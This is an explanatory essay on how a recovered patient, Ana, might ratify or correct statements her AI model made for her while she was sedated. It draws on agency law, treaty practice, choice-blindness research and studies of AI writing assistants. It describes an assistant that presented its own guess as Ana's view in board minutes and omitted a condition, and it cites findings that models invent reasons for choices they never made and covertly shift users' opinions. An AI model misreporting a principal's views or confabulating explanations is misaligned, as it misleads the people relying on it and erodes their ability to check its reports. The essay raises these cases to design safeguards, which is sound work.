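When Ana wakes after three weeks, someone can ask her whether she agrees with what her assistant said for her. Suppose the assistant also agreed, without her permission, to sell her car to a neighbour for £6,000. Ana can decide whether to accept that too. *Ratification* is the principal's later approval of something said or done without authority, and in law it usually has the same effect as permission given beforehand.

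### What her approval requires

A principal can only ratify what she knows about. DeMott, comparing several legal systems in *Ratification*, explains that the principal must know all the material facts and approve something specific. In one American case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client got the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that by accepting it he had approved the settlement. The court held that this was not clear, because nothing in the papers he signed indicated approval. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another of its model jury instructions, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. If Ana glances at a summary from her hospital bed and murmurs "fine", she probably hasn't ratified what it describes.

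Silence can count as approval, for example if the principal keeps the money or if past dealings lead the other side to read her silence as consent. Ana honoured her assistant's agreements for six years, so she should object promptly once she knows about the car.

Ana may also be unable to approve a sale she likes. In the United States, she needs capacity only when she ratifies the sale. English and Scots law also require her to have had capacity when the agent acted, and she was sedated then. DeMott thinks this restriction is unwarranted for individuals, because it lets the other side back out of a deal it made willingly.

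Most legal systems don't let a principal keep the parts of a deal that benefit her and deny the other side the rest. If she keeps the deal, she also becomes liable for how the agent obtained it. If the assistant told the neighbour that the car had never been in an accident, Ana becomes responsible for that statement when she accepts the £6,000.

### When approval comes too late

Ratification lets the principal wait before deciding. Ana can refuse the sale if similar cars now sell for £7,000 and approve it if they sell for £5,000. Countries limit this advantage differently. DeMott reports that a buyer may withdraw before the principal ratifies under American law, but not under English law. In Germany, the buyer can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. Under that rule, Ana could lose the sale a week before she woke, unless the law made an exception for her sedation.

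Other acts can't be left for later approval. If a doctor doesn't resuscitate Ana because the assistant wrongly told him she would refuse, she will never review the statement. The assistant should therefore never act because she will probably approve later. Before acting, it should consider what anyone could still undo if she objected. If they could undo nothing, it needs her permission in advance.

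### Provisional statements

Diplomats often negotiate a text before their governments have agreed to it. Under Article 8 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an unauthorised person's act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Under Article 12, a representative's signature *ad referendum*, meaning subject to the government's confirmation, becomes a full signature if the government confirms it. Until then, the provisional signature can fix the wording under Article 10, so both sides know what is awaiting approval.

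If Ana's permissions allowed it, her assistant could send the board something similar:

> This is a provisional suggestion from Ana's assistant. Ana has not seen it, and it is not her position. The suggestion is to ask the charity whether tenants could keep their present rents. If Ana has not confirmed it in writing by 31 July, it is withdrawn.

This works for a proposal that the board can leave alone until Ana answers, but it works badly for an opinion, which can influence people as soon as they read it. Members may remember the suggestion about rents and forget that it was marked "provisional". Ana's confirmation would also be worthless if the board sold the building before she answered, so the board would need a rule like Article 18, which forbids a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification from defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

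### The report she is owed

An agent who wants the principal to excuse a breach of loyalty must first disclose every fact that he knows, or should know, would reasonably affect her judgment. The American Law Institute makes an exception if she has made clear that she doesn't want to know. This is a good standard for the assistant's report to Ana, which should include for each statement:

- the exact words, with the date;
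- everyone who received them, including people who are known to have heard them second-hand;
- the passage in the record that supports them, or an admission that there is none;
- what the assistant withheld, including relevant passages, questions it refused and messages that Dilys stopped;
- anything people have done as a result.

Software should compile this report from the log, because a model can be persuaded to explain things it never did. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 language models choose between two answers, then calmly told each one that it had picked the other. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasons were still in the conversation, and 51.7% of the time when only its choice was. Six of the models caught almost every false claim either way. But if the deputy chair asks the assistant why it told him that Ana was keen, when it never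 did, the assistant may still invent a reason.

Ana will be tired and may still be confused, so the report should begin with statements that people could still act on. The rest can wait until she is well enough to judge them.

### Correcting what people heard

In some countries a ratification can be valid even if the principal tells nobody about it, but a correction is useless unless it reaches the people who heard the original statement. Suppose six board members heard a false statement about Ana's view and each repeated it to three different tenants. A correction sent only to the board reaches 6 of the 24 people who heard the statement. If half the members forward the correction to everyone they told, it reaches 15. A notice to the whole building would reach all 24, but it would also tell many people that Ana had been ill. That may be acceptable if the false statement was about a sale that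 affects every tenant, but not if it was a remark about her brother.

The correction should also replace the mistake with something true. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read about a warehouse fire. A report first mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one revealed that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did if they also learned of another cause. "Ana had taken no position" is therefore better than "Please disregard the previous message".

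If the mistake is in the minutes, the secretary should put a note beside the original line, because someone who looks up the June minutes next year may never open July's.

### Defending choices they never made

Ana's approval is not strong evidence of the assistant's accuracy, because people often don't notice when someone misreports their views. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

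People can also fail to notice when their stated opinions have been changed. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to political questions during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

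The depth of the effect is less clear. The Swedish experiment shifted people's voting intentions, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shift in Argentina. Its participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Memory may be more vulnerable. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people later tried to recall their original answers. Where they had missed an alteration, 68% of the recalled answers had moved towards the false version, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed at all. An inaccurate report could therefore change what Ana remembers thinking.

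Wu repeated the experiment with pairs of AI-written answers, and the 50 participants missed 91% of 200 swaps. They had no stake in the answers, and somebody was deceiving them about what they had just chosen. Ana knows her tenants and knows that the assistant wrote the statements, so she would probably catch more.

### How AI text changes its users' views

An AI can influence what people believe they think even when nobody swaps anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most people who used an assistant thought its suggestions were balanced.

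In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues report the same effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions in the first experiment moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. In the second, the researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, so they could see how each person's opinion changed. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. It is not known how long the shift lasts.

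*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Its analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, with 19 interviews, found that writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on what they read. They still felt in full control. The assistants in the earlier experiments were deliberately biased, and Ana will be reading rather than writing. But if she reads a fluent account of her position before recalling it herself, she too may start from the assistant's version.

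A person may also approve a text without realising how others will read it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political questions, then gave them AI versions to edit until these reflected their opinions. The writers changed only 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63% of the time. But readers who didn't know which version was which judged the writers to be more extreme and more confident when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning a new group about this effect changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred.

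An assistant can also make Ana sound milder than she is. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of AI raised the share of essays that stayed neutral on the question by 69%. So nobody can correct for the distortion by assuming that Ana is always a little milder than her assistant makes her sound. It would be better to ask a board member to write down what he took her position to be, and to show her that too.

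### What approval is still worth

A small calculation shows how much approval adds. Suppose 80% of the assistant's statements match what Ana would have said. She approves 95% of those, but also 60% of the others, because they sound reasonable. If she approves a statement, the chance that it matched is

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%,

up from 80%. If she rejects it, the chance falls to 33%, so a rejection tells us much more. Now suppose she gives her own view before seeing the statement, and only 20% of the wrong statements happen to agree with it. Agreement then raises the chance to 95%.

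Ana's approval is weak evidence of what she thought in June, but it settles what she is answerable for from now on. Even if what she read influenced her, as friends and newspapers influence people, she can still make an informed decision to stand by it, which is all that ratification requires.

Dilys can keep the two apart by asking in this order:

1. She describes the question and the facts as they stood at the time, without the assistant's answer.
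2. Ana says what she would have wanted said, to whom, and how sure she is.
3. She reads the statement, its basis, what the assistant left out, and how the audience understood it.
4. She approves, rejects or amends it. Dilys keeps both answers.
5. If the matter is important, Dilys asks again a week later.

Asking Ana first preserves what she thought beforehand, so a later reader can see whether her view changed. She can still be influenced, though. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the writers had all written their own paragraphs before they saw the AI's, and most still preferred the AI's.

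### How recovered patients judge decisions

There is little direct evidence on how patients judge statements made for them while they lacked capacity, but psychiatry offers a related case. Priebe and colleagues (2010) interviewed people in 11 European countries who had been admitted to hospital against their will. Depending on the country, between 39% and 71% thought after one month that the admission had been right, and between 46% and 86% thought so after three months. Later approval is therefore common but far from certain, and it depends partly on when people are asked. About three in ten of those first interviewed had dropped out by the third month, and they may have been less likely to approve.

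These patients were judging what hospitals did, not anyone's account of their wishes. Ana could be glad that she had dialysis and still be angry if her assistant had invented her consent. Survivors' opinions are also a biased sample, because they leave out patients who died because someone wrongly reported that they had refused treatment.

### Ana reviews three statements

Suppose the conversation with the deputy chair went as badly as in the thirteen-day example, and the false line is in the minutes of 17 June. In July, Dilys takes Ana through the report.

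| | Visitors | Sale to the charity | Dialysis for life |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant said | "Her assistant infers from her messages that she would want her sister to visit, but not colleagues." | "Ana supports the sale to the charity, provided tenants can stay." | "In March Ana said no to dialysis for life." |
| Audience | The nurses | The board | Her sister |
| Basis | Messages from an earlier hospital stay | None. It came from the assistant's own summary. | The entry of 8 March |
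| What it left out | Nothing important | She had asked it not to guess | She might accept after talking to someone who had lived that way for years |
| Ana's answer before seeing it | "My sister, yes. Nobody from work." | "I hadn't decided." | "I'd say yes now." |
| Her verdict | Approved | Rejected | True in March, but she has changed her mind |

Ana's approval of the assistant's answer about visitors is fairly good evidence, because she gave the same answer before she saw the assistant's. But it covers only one easy question and doesn't show that the assistant can infer her views on treatment.

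The line about the sale needs a correction, and Ana can now write it herself:

> The minutes of 17 June record that I support the sale to the housing charity. I had taken no position. I was in hospital, and my assistant presented its own guess as my view. If you told anyone that I support the sale, please forward this message to them. If the mistake affected your vote, please tell the secretary before the next meeting.

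Ana has now read the offer and thinks she may well vote for it. The deputy suggests leaving the minutes alone, since they have turned out to be right. She refuses, because they record a decision she hadn't made. They also did some harm, because everyone believed she was satisfied and so nobody asked the charity about rents, which she would have raised. She can vote for the sale in July, and her vote can be recorded with that date.

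The assistant quoted Ana accurately on dialysis but left out an important condition. In the hospital she met a man who had been on dialysis for eleven years, which she had said might change her mind. Dilys adds a new entry to the record and keeps the old one with its date. She tells Ana's sister and the doctor about the change and the omitted condition. Ana has just been very ill, so Dilys will ask her again in the autumn. If Ana's advance directive also refuses dialysis for life, Ana must change that herself.

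### When nobody comes back

If Ana had died, her assistant would have lost its authority as soon as it found out, under the American Law Institute's rule for agents. The assistant would still have to give the report to her executor, because the board might be acting on the false minutes. If she had survived without regaining capacity, a guardian or a court could review the statements and stop the assistant, but neither could tell the board that she had approved them.

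Under Article 994 of China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over harm to interests such as the person's name, likeness and reputation. If there are none, other close relatives can sue. Shi and DiFranzo add that guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, issued on 7 September 2026, covers AI uses that infringe these interests and what providers must do once somebody notifies them.

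American rules vary by state. Since 2025, California has prohibited using a digital replica of a dead celebrity's voice or likeness in a film or recording without the rights holder's consent, with exceptions such as news and parody. The law covers realistic imitations of people whose identity has commercial value. It would probably not cover a plain email claiming that a dead co-operative chair had supported a sale. Generally, nobody can sue for defaming the dead either. Sometimes the audience has to object instead, as the defendant did over the Pelkey video.

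These laws let relatives protect a dead person, but relatives often guess wrong about what that person thought, and they may inherit whatever is at stake. Their consent can also be treated as covering more than they agreed to. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between approving a reconstruction of someone, a particular task for it, and its indefinite use. A daughter who agrees to a recorded greeting at a memorial has not agreed to let a company sell her father's advice for ten years.

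The safest rule lets any close relative stop new statements in a dead person's name, but lets none of them authorise new opinions. The veto should not cover dated quotations that the person had allowed others to share. Otherwise, Ana's brother could suppress her letter against the developer because he wanted the sale. The board could still read that letter after Ana's death, and her sister could tell the members, in her own name, what she believed Ana would have thought of the charity.
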